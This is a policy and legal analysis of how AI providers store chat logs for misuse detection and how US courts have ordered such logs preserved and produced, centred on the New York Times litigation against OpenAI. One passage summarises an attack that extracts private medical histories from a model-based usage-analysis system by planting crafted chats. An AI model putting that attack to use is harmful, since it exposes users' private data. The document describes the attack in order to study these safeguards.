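By December, customers could use both systems, though neither was the default. OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that Anthropic's business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. EFS is in public beta on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with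 Microsoft Foundry to follow.

### Anthropic's own 30-day store

A customer that uses the most capable models without EFS or the exception relies on Anthropic's access controls. Automated systems scan the stored text, and by default no employee can read it. If these systems flag something, one of a small set of approved reviewers can open the flagged text, and a tamper-proof log records the access. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and get "access transparency" logs, which show when Anthropic's staff opened their data.

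Anthropic has reworded these promises since June. The June version of *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. The current version lists a flag for potential harm as one example of a reason for review, which leaves room for others. In June, Anthropic said it would keep text beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it, but under the current version a flag is enough.

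In the June version, Anthropic also promised that reviewers' software would prevent them from exporting, copying or downloading text. The current version omits this promise. Anthropic may well still use the same software, but a customer that depends on the restriction should get it written into the contract.

A small change also affects who holds the data for customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The June version said the text would stay in "your AWS environment", which suggests the customer's own account. The current version says only that it stays in AWS.

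### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, and Anthropic's announcement together describe five steps:

1. The system transfers prompts and answers to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Google. After that, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy of its own.
2. The customer encrypts the text with its own keys, decides who has access and logs each access.
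3. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. It also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer can feed it into its existing security software.
5. The customer's staff read the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do.

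On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud company runs the scanning software and the data stays within its systems. Customers of these services have to trust both Anthropic's design and Amazon or Google to operate the scanner properly.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company can say it uses EFS without ruling out review by Anthropic's staff. Anyone judging a supplier's policy needs to know which of the three the supplier has turned on.

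Customers can store the text "under their own retention policies", according to The Stack. Anthropic's announcement gives no minimum period. If a customer could delete everything after three days, the software would lose most of the history that justified the June rule.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they also have to pay people to handle the alerts. A bank with a round-the-clock security team might stop an attack like the three-hour cloud takeover described earlier, but a small firm might not open the alert until morning.

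### OpenAI's three arrangements

OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes three arrangements whose names are easy to confuse. The first, ZDR with Private Safety Processing, stores less than EFS does. Convective describes how it works, based on OpenAI's implementation guide:

1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts that prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with a 30-day expiry. The customer must not delete them earlier.
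3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is, but no copy of the text.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.
5. If they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert.

OpenAI can restrict the customer's access based on that signal. The customer can appeal and choose to share text to support its case.

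This store, like any that holds mostly flagged text, gives reviewers little of the surrounding conversation. Suppose the classifier refers 2% of an ordinary user's requests and 10% of an attacker's, as in the earlier example, and the sampling rule selects 1% of the rest. The store would hold about 3% of the ordinary user's requests. Of an attacker's 100 requests, it would hold about ten that the classifier referred and about one of the other 90. The sampling rate is invented, but any low rate would give a similar result.

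The other two arrangements let OpenAI hold the text itself. OpenAI reserves the right to make certain models ineligible for zero data retention for certain customers, after telling them in writing. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called "Eyes Off", it then stores encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and bars its staff from reading them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can store text that its classifiers flag and have people review it. It reserves this for cases where doing so is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

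OpenAI can therefore still do to individual customers what Anthropic did to all of its customers in June. A targeted rule affects fewer people, and OpenAI promises advance notice, but a customer can't treat ZDR as permanent. Of the 28 endpoints OpenAI lists, only three are eligible for Private Retention and Safety Retention, compared with 13 for ZDR. A customer moved to either arrangement may also have to change its software.

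| Arrangement | Text stored | Where | Which provider staff can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day store | All prompts and answers | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| EFS with all three options | Prompts and answers in a rolling window | Customer's cloud account | None |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Referred and sampled exchanges | Customer's cloud account | None, unless the customer shares it |
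| OpenAI, Private Retention | Flagged and sampled exchanges | OpenAI's infrastructure | None, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged exchanges | OpenAI | Reviewers |

The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material applies to all three of OpenAI's arrangements.

### What the customer's encryption key protects

Software can't look for an attack in text it can't read, so a customer that holds the key must let the provider's software use it. OpenAI's documentation describes how this can work in its general system of customer-managed keys. OpenAI's software creates a data key to encrypt the text, and the customer's key service encrypts that data key with a second key, which OpenAI never sees. To read the text, OpenAI's software sends a request to the customer's service to decrypt the data key, and OpenAI requires permission to make these requests.

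The customer can withdraw that permission, and its key service can record every request for a key. Stolen files would be unreadable without the keys. But an intruder who took over the scanning software, or an engineer at the provider who secretly altered it, could request keys just as the software does.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes using hardware to reduce this risk. Confidential computing isolates a program's memory from the people who operate the machine. With remote attestation, a chip signs a statement identifying exactly which program is running. A customer's key service could then release keys only to a version of the scanner that an auditor had examined.

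Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Providers need to update the scanner as attackers change their methods, and each update is a new program to examine. A provider could in principle use an automatic update to install a scanner that copies the text, but if customers check each update first, the scanner may be weeks out of date.

An independent audit should test the running system as well as the written policy. The auditor could try to obtain a customer's text the way an engineer would during an outage, and check whether the index or the alerts reveal anything about the conversations. The auditor should also plant test attacks in the traffic, since a system that protects privacy perfectly could still be poor at detecting misuse.

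### When the customer is the suspect

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose key has been stolen or whose employee is using Claude to break into a database. But if the customer is the attacker, the alert warns the attacker and leaves it in control of the evidence. The operator of the biological research platform described earlier would have received the Safety Case about its own users.

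OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI gets at least a category and a severity. Anthropic's announcement explains what the customer receives but not what Anthropic learns. Anthropic still screens such a customer's individual requests, but these systems were meant to improve on single-request checks.

Both companies limit the risk by choosing which customers are eligible. A large bank is fairly easy to vet, but a start-up that sells a coding tool to thousands of strangers is harder, because some of its users may be dishonest even if the start-up is honest.

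Even when the provider receives an alert, it may struggle to act without the conversation text. In the earlier example, counting flags caught about 155 innocent accounts for each attacker. Suppose the provider asked all of these accounts to share their conversations, and 90% of the innocent ones agreed while every attacker refused. About 16 innocent accounts would still refuse for each attacker, so only about 6% of refusals would come from attackers. Law firms and hospitals would be among those refusing, because they often can't share such text.

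Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about OpenAI's preview in August. He argued that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer without reducing it, and that OpenAI's system does not replace a company's own forensic records (CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026)). A customer that adopts either design should keep its own record of what its agents did, especially with OpenAI's, which stores only some exchanges.

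Customer-held storage also makes it harder to link accounts belonging to different companies. Software that can read each customer's store may still need permission to compare the stores, or the provider has to keep scores or embeddings outside them. The problem is reduced because large networks of fraudulent accounts usually consist of accounts that wouldn't qualify for customer-held storage, so the provider keeps their logs itself.

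### Showing analysts groups instead of people

A provider that holds the text can still limit how much of it people read. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Clio*, lets analysts study patterns of use without opening conversations:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
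3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and software removes groups with too few users.
4. A model checks the descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. The pattern across these conversations broke the rules, even though no single conversation did.

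That success depended on the network being large. The rule that removes small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it can also hide a lone attacker. Anthropic also had to trace the group back to its accounts to ban the spammers, so it couldn't have relied on anonymous summaries alone.

Clio's privacy protections rely largely on models following instructions to omit private details. *Cliopatra* (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat these protections by adding chats written to be grouped with a target's. In tests on invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom could extract the target's medical history from Clio's output in 39% of cases. The rate came close to 100% when other models ran Clio and the attacker knew more about the target. The model that checks Clio's descriptions missed major leaks. The attacker must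 see Clio's output, so a provider that shows it only to a few employees is at less risk than one that publishes it.

*Urania* (2025) replaces these instructions with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. In the simplest version, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

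The same limit restricts detection. If ε is 1 and analysts accept a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that the published output raises an alarm about an attacker who contributes only one conversation is at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%. For five conversations the multiplier is e^5, or about 148, so the formula no longer rules out reliable detection. Differential privacy can therefore suit the study of large campaigns, but a provider looking for one dangerous person needs another method.

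None of these methods reduces storage by itself, because the software needs the conversations to summarise them. A provider could run the summaries every day, delete the text and keep only the groups, but it could not then check the conversations when a group looked suspicious.

### Why consumers are not offered these designs

Private Safety Processing is for eligible business and API customers, and The Next Web notes that settings for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans are unchanged. Anthropic's EFS is also for organisations. Someone asking about an illness on a personal plan therefore gets less protection from the provider's staff than an eligible bank asking about its quarterly accounts.

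There are practical reasons for this. Most people don't have a cloud account or a security team, and a provider can't vet hundreds of millions of users. If alerts went only to the user, a person planning an attack would be the only one to see them.

Some of the controls would still work for consumers. A provider could let only software read unflagged safety copies, as OpenAI does under Private Retention. It could also tell users when an employee or contractor opens one of their chats, as Anthropic's access transparency logs do for organisations. For a safety investigation, it could delay the notice until the case closed. This wouldn't require new storage, and it would let users check promises they now have to take on trust.

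### Can a court reach logs that the customer holds?

A court can still order the release of logs that have been moved to the customer. In US federal lawsuits, a party must produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control", which clearly includes text in a company's own cloud account. A court can also order a company that isn't part of the lawsuit to hand over evidence.

Having customers store the logs mainly changes who has to respond to a legal demand for them. Someone suing OpenAI who wanted the text of many companies' conversations would have to seek it from each company separately, which is slower and more expensive than making one demand to OpenAI. OpenAI could still have to produce its index and alerts. An opponent might also argue that OpenAI controls the text because its software can read it. OpenAI could reply that it may use the text only for safety checks and that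 the customer can cut off access.

Under the new designs, a customer that previously stored nothing may have 30 days of exchanges in its own account, along with alerts that label some of them as suspicious. These records would be evidence in a lawsuit, and an opponent would find the alerts useful even if most were false. Encryption is unlikely to excuse the customer from producing the text, though the customer may need OpenAI's help if decrypting the records also requires OpenAI's key.

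Private Retention offers much less protection from a court, because OpenAI holds the text and its promise that no employee will read it has an exception for legal requirements. A court could therefore issue an order to OpenAI without going through the customer.

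## When a court orders a whole store of logs kept or handed over

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build AI models and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them for users. Other news organisations and groups of authors brought similar cases, which a federal court in New York now handles together. The news organisations asked for users' conversations with ChatGPT to show what it produces. Nearly all of those users have no connection with the case.

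### The US rules on keeping and handing over evidence

A company must start preserving relevant evidence once it has reason to expect a lawsuit, even if no one has filed one yet. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a New York federal court held that a company must then suspend its routine deletion and put a legal hold in place. The duty covers evidence that may be relevant, so the company can usually keep deleting everything else.

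Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden of discovery outweighs its likely benefit. The court must also limit discovery when a party could get the same information in a less burdensome way. It can issue a protective order restricting who may see sensitive material and what they may do with it.

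Rule 37 sets the penalties:

| Rule | What the court must find | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| 37(b) | A party disobeyed a discovery order | Exclude evidence, treat disputed facts as proved, award costs |
| 37(e)(1) | A party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence it had a duty to keep, nothing can replace it, and the loss harms the other side | Only what is needed to cure the harm |
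| 37(e)(2) | The same failure and loss, with intent to deprive the other side of the evidence | Presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against the party |

Losing data after a specific court order is riskier than losing it under the general duty to preserve evidence, because courts in New York have imposed Rule 37(b) sanctions for negligence alone. Rule 37(e) does not apply to logs a company deleted before it had a duty to keep them.

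### The preservation order of May 2025

The Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve ChatGPT's output. A year later, the news organisations told the court that OpenAI was still deleting chats on its usual schedule. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pretrial disputes, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete, and whether any law prevented this.

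By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep such chats without an order. On 13 May, in *Order* (2025), Wang directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The directive applied until the court issued a further order.

OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of other conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang responded with the hypothetical example of a user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If such users delete more often than others, the remaining chats will understate the copying, no matter how many there are. Three days after the first order, in another *Order* (2025), Wang refused to reconsider, but left open whether the deleted chats were relevant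 enough to justify the burden of keeping them.

Preserving logs first and arguing about proportionality later makes sense because deletion can't be reversed. But the court relied on a hypothetical when it took away many people's ability to delete their chats. In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) complained that the court had acted without "any record evidence" that such a broad order was justified.

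District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case and can overturn Wang's decisions, rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

This inference can be tested, and in June 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025) ordered a sampling exercise to find out whether deleted chats differed from retained ones. OpenAI searched its recent logs for the exercise, but the results are blacked out in the public court papers, so outsiders can't tell whether the inference was right.

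### Whom the order covered and when it ended

Wang clarified the order's scope at a hearing on 27 May. OpenAI then told its users that the order didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). It did apply to ordinary API customers and to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including temporary chats about sensitive subjects such as illness. Under ZDR, OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. For Enterprise accounts, it maintains that the logs are not in its "possession, custody, or control".

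Wang stressed at the hearing that the chats would not become public and that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. In October, the court approved a change that ended the duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) explains that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already segregated. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts the news organisations had flagged.

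The order lasted 136 days, from 13 May to late September. OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so when the order began it could still have had chats that users deleted in mid-April. By the end, it could have held 166 days of deleted chats, more than five times the usual 30 or so. OpenAI may still have copies of some chats deleted that summer, since no later order allowing it to erase them appears to be public.

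### How large the whole store is

Published reports differ on what share of OpenAI's logs the news organisations eventually received. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes 20 million chats as 0.5% of the total but also mentions tens of billions of logs. The two figures can't both be right, because 20 million is 0.5% of four billion.

The court record supports the larger total. In May 2025, Wang quoted OpenAI as saying it was preserving "tens of billions of conversations", and in December she wrote that discovery had shrunk "from tens of billions to 20 million" logs. The sample is at most 0.2% of the store, and less than 0.1% if the store holds more than 20 billion conversations.

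### How many chats the news organisations needed

In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion chats. They later reduced this to 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million. The news organisations accepted, though they say they reserved the right to ask for more. In August they chose nearly 20 million chats from a list of metadata.

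The size matters because the copying they were looking for is rare. They and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were relevant to their works. Statisticians can work out the necessary sample with Cochran's formula, *n* = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*², where *p* is the expected share, *e* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the sizes proposed, and for the five million records that a California court ordered in a case against Anthropic, it gives:

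| Sample | Relevant chats expected | Margin of error, relative to the share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50 to 300 | 28% to 11% |
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | 14% to 6% |
| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | 6% to 2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | 2% to 0.7% |

OpenAI had a good argument for a smaller sample. Sampling 120 million chats instead of 20 million would have exposed six times as many chats and made the estimate only about two and a half times as precise. An estimate within 14% is probably good enough for a dispute about whether copying is common or rare.

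### The fight over handing over the full sample

In October 2025 the news organisations asked for all 20 million chats in the sample, but OpenAI wanted to hand over only the relevant ones. The news organisations said OpenAI was breaking an agreement, while OpenAI said it had offered the sample only for searching.

OpenAI (2025) made its fullest case in a brief of 10 December. It argued that, by the news organisations' own estimate, more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing in particular to do with their works. It proposed finding the rest with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in an article. It also argued that the parties could learn how people use ChatGPT in general from the labels that classifiers assign to chats, without reading the text.

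The brief also argued that the users, who had the most to lose, had "no opportunity to object". The sample contained their finances, immigration problems and confidential business plans. One user tried to join the case in June 2025 to protect his chats, but Wang refused to let him. OpenAI called the production one of the largest transfers of private information that a US federal trial court had ever ordered.

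OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a trial judge ordered defendants to hand over thousands of wiretapped calls. The appeals court overturned the order because the judge had not properly weighed the privacy of hundreds of innocent people on those calls and should have limited disclosure to relevant conversations. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), another New York judge used search terms to narrow a demand for chat logs from a weight-loss app.

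The news organisations also had strong arguments. In a letter of 12 November, News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern a "pretext" for withholding evidence. They also didn't want to reveal their legal strategy by giving their opponent search terms. Even a tiny share of a very large store can involve a lot of copying. If 0.001% of ten billion chats are relevant, that is 100,000 chats.

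The news organisations' best argument concerned OpenAI's defence. US law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news articles. Chats that contain no article are evidence for that claim, so the news organisations needed a way to test it.

On 7 November, in a third *Order*, Wang granted the request for all 20 million chats. She denied reconsideration on 3 December, and the next day told OpenAI to give the same chats to the authors who were suing it. She found that chats containing the news organisations' articles were relevant to their claims and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence. She distinguished *Noom* because the chats outside the search terms in that case had not been relevant.

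Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. He wrote that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. District judges usually apply this deferential test when they review a magistrate judge's discovery order, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have ordered the same thing.

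### Testing the court's reasons

*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists three safeguards that Wang relied on: a much smaller number of chats, de-identification and the protective order. Stein added that users had a weaker privacy interest than the people whose phones the government had tapped in *Rajaratnam*, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no precedent requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible.

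Unlike people whose calls are wiretapped, users choose to send their words to OpenAI. But they do so to get an answer, and few would expect a newspaper's lawyers to read them. The voluntary disclosure argument would apply equally to email stored by a provider, which most people consider private. Stein also treated OpenAI's routine storage of the chats as a reason to give their privacy less weight, so under his reasoning a provider's retention policy can affect its users' protection in court.

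Reducing the sample to 20 million chats protects only the people whose conversations are left out of it.

OpenAI's de-identification process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. It is not designed to remove medical details, source code or trading strategies, which can sometimes identify the writer. OpenAI reminded the court that in 2006, after AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

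Under a protective order, the lawyers and experts who receive the chats risk punishment if they misuse them, so they are much less likely than an ordinary contractor to leak them deliberately. But they still read the chats. The appeals court in *Rajaratnam* held that a protective order was not enough because the people who receive private material still see it.

Together, these safeguards make serious harm to any one user unlikely. But they don't explain why the news organisations needed the full text of all 20 million chats. OpenAI says that Wang didn't acknowledge its alternative in either of her orders.

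The court could have reached a better compromise by letting the news organisations run their own search software on all 20 million chats inside a secure system, then read only the matches and 100,000 other chats chosen at random. Finding rare copying requires searching millions of chats, but software can do most of that work. A much smaller random sample is enough to learn how people generally use ChatGPT. If 2% of chats concern news, a sample of 100,000 is enough to estimate that share to within about 0.1 percentage points. About 99.5% of the chats would have gone unread, and the news organisations wouldn't have had to trust OpenAI's searches.

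The main objection is that matching words would miss summaries and paraphrases. A language model could look for those too, but the parties would have to test how many it missed.

### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI handed over the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the main stage of discovery ended.

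In November, Wang had cited OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" as a reason to order production. By January she thought OpenAI had redacted too much. These positions are consistent if the extra redactions removed evidence without protecting anyone. In their July 2026 request for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that even the second version hid some of their own names and web addresses, which didn't need to be hidden to protect users. A provider can't expect a court to accept unlimited redaction in exchange for disclosure, and redaction protects users less when the other side needs to search the text.

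### The 88 million additional chats

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of chats, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), required the parties to agree on a way to de-identify the chats and protect users' privacy.

OpenAI had created these collections for its own research. According to the News Plaintiffs, it had gathered the 78 million chats by June 2023, six months before the Times sued. They were part of Project Giraffe, its internal effort to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted text. OpenAI had already removed personal identifiers from them.

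Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the chats are valuable evidence because they predate OpenAI's filter to block such repetition. But they contain no answers for which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web, so the sample of 20 million conversations remained the main source for those.

OpenAI argued that the collections were incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same conversations as the sample. In May 2026 it said that the larger collection had been available to the news organisations since April 2025, on a computer it had set up for inspecting training data. The news organisations reply that OpenAI had resisted handing it over for months. A research copy that OpenAI made to improve its product became evidence in a case about that product, and deleting the original chats would not have removed the copy.

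### The request for sanctions

The news organisations first asked for sanctions over missing logs in January 2026, and Wang put off a decision in March. In their July request, they make two main accusations. They say OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, including virtually all of its API logs, and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it already had tools for searching tens of millions of chats.

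They ask the court to treat it as proved that ChatGPT repeated their work on a substantial scale, to stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. They also want OpenAI to pay their costs and to be barred from relying on the sample of 20 million logs.

OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. It had earlier explained that it compresses older chats for long-term storage and can't search their text without decompressing them. This limit would be consistent with OpenAI having search tools for separate collections, but it doesn't explain why the company took so long to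 describe them clearly.

OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chats selected for the sample because they had been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. News Plaintiffs put the replaced chats at 10% of the sample, although these two figures add up to about 9%. The timing of the deletions also matters, because the general duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI was still preparing the sample until December. Even after September, it would be hard to justify deleting a chat that the other side had already selected.

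The harm from the deletions depends on whether Wang's hypothetical was right. If deleted chats were no more likely than others to contain copied articles, losing 5% of the sample would remove about 5% of the evidence, and the replacements would make up for it. If deleted chats were ten times as likely to contain them, the missing 5% would have held about a third of the relevant chats. The redacted results of the 2025 sampling exercise may be the best evidence on this question.

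Intent will be harder to prove than harm, because OpenAI deleted these chats under a published policy, often at users' request, which is a more innocent explanation than hiding evidence. But Rule 37(b) doesn't require intent, and the May order explicitly covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete. The request is therefore strongest for deletions between 13 May and 26 September 2025, if the news organisations can show that OpenAI didn't take reasonable steps to prevent those deletions.

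No ruling on the July request appears to be public as of early December 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI has asked Stein in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) to decide important parts of the case without a trial. Stein had not ruled on that request as of 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Anthropic, Microsoft and the Times's own chats

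In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. The court used Cochran's formula to set the sample size at five million records, each containing a prompt and an answer. It later ordered Anthropic to hand over the whole sample. Wang relied on this decision in November 2025.

The comparison is weaker than Wang made it sound. OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic had offered to produce the full sample, so the California court never had to decide whether to compel it. The sentence Wang quoted from that court is about the publishers' need for privacy while they reviewed the records, not about the privacy of Claude's users. OpenAI's sample was also more than four times as large in practice, because it consisted of whole conversations, many with several prompts and answers.

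Microsoft is a defendant in the New York litigation, and Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the news organisations have asked for logs from its Copilot assistant too. No published ruling appears to set a sample for Microsoft comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The right sample size depends on how rare the disputed conduct is and how precisely the court needs to measure it, so it would be a mistake to treat 20 million as a standard figure.

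OpenAI also asked for the logs of ChatExplorer, an internal Times tool that uses OpenAI's models, arguing that they would show that AI helps journalism. The Times invoked the legal protection for reporters' sources and unpublished work, and Wang refused the request. OpenAI has some reason to complain that the Times, a party to the case, kept its chats private while ChatGPT users with no part in it could not. But protecting journalists' sources is a specific legal interest, and few ChatGPT users could claim anything similar.

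At the May 2025 hearing, Wang chose a more protective method for OpenAI's API logs, telling the parties to use classifiers and information other than the text. Parties can therefore investigate a large store of logs without bulk disclosure, though this method works best when nobody needs to know exactly what the model wrote.

### The conflict with European law

An American order to preserve every deleted chat can conflict with the right to erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An American order doesn't qualify for the exception for legal duties, but the exception for legal claims isn't limited to claims in European courts, so a provider could rely on it to keep chats that are likely to matter. The provider would find it harder to justify keeping everyone's deleted chats when perhaps one in 100,000 is relevant.

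OpenAI (2025) immediately raised the general problem, telling Wang in a letter of 14 May 2025 that the order required it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang had already asked in January for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not", and she considered it unanswered when she issued the order. A provider that wants an exception for European users should be ready to name the specific law, the people it protects and a narrower way to preserve the evidence.

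Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose data is recognised or enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, a company may still have another lawful ground for the transfer. For example, Article 49 allows transfers that are necessary for legal claims. European regulators advise companies to consider sending anonymised data first, then data with names replaced, and to send fully identifiable data only if neither is enough.

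Article 48 therefore applies more directly to handing chats over than to keeping them, although keeping them under a preservation order can still violate the rules on erasure and storage. De-identifying the chats may also reduce the conflict, because data may fall outside the GDPR for a recipient who has no reasonable way of linking it to a person. But Li identified scientists from their interviews, so a provider shouldn't assume that a recipient can't link ordinary chats to people.

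In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law restricting disclosure, such as a European one, does not stop an American court from ordering disclosure. The court should weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and what each country has at stake. A demand for every user's chats is weak on several of these factors, and would be much stronger if it were limited to chats that match particular articles.

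A provider subject to both legal systems risks sanctions in New York if it disobeys the order and a GDPR fine if it complies, but the American judge can act much sooner. The provider can reduce both risks by proposing a narrower order at the start. For example, it could offer to preserve only chats that match the disputed works, or only a random sample of deleted chats from Europe. The sample would also let the court test whether people who delete their chats behave differently from other users.

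### Which logs a later lawsuit can reach

What a court can order depends largely on what still exists when the duty to preserve begins:

| Record at that time | What an opponent can usually get |
|---|---|
| Log already deleted on schedule | Nothing, and no sanction under Rule 37(e) |
| Text never stored under ZDR | No text from the provider, but possibly the customer's own copy |
| Safety log due for deletion | Whatever is relevant and proportionate, and the provider must stop deleting it |
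| Saved chat history | Whatever is relevant and proportionate, possibly years of it |
| Research or training copy | The same, even if the original is gone |

A log's purpose doesn't protect it from a court order. Even if a provider keeps text only to catch hackers and lets only its software read it, a court can order the provider to hand it over in a copyright case. This is a real drawback of keeping unflagged text for 30 days. The larger exposure in OpenAI's case came from saved histories and research collections, which no 30-day safety rule would have removed.

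A provider that wants a short retention schedule has to adopt it before it expects a dispute. If it shortens the schedule after receiving a letter that threatens a lawsuit, it may destroy evidence it already has a duty to keep. Large AI companies face so many lawsuits that they may rarely be free of such a duty, but each duty covers only evidence relevant to that case. For example, a copyright claim about news articles doesn't automatically require a provider to keep every user's medical questions.

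Early deletion can also hurt the provider, because a company that deletes everything after 30 days can't later pick out the conversations that help its defence. OpenAI relies on users' chats to argue that most uses of ChatGPT are harmless, and in the Raine case it used transcripts to respond to the family's account.

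## When police or an opponent want one person's chats

The copyright suits involve millions of strangers' chats, but police and most opponents in court want one person's. They can get these chats from the provider or the person's phone, or make the person hand them over. A provider's retention policy strongly affects what they can get from its servers, but has less effect on what they can get from the phone or the person.

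### The routes in US law

The Stored Communications Act, passed in 1986, limits when certain companies may disclose their customers' communications. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US police need a search warrant or its equivalent for the text of chats. To get a warrant, they must show a judge probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. For account data, such as a name, email address and payment details, they need only a subpoena, which investigators can often issue without a judge. Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that xAI's policy requires a "subpoena, court order, or warrant" without making clear which one police need for the text of chats.

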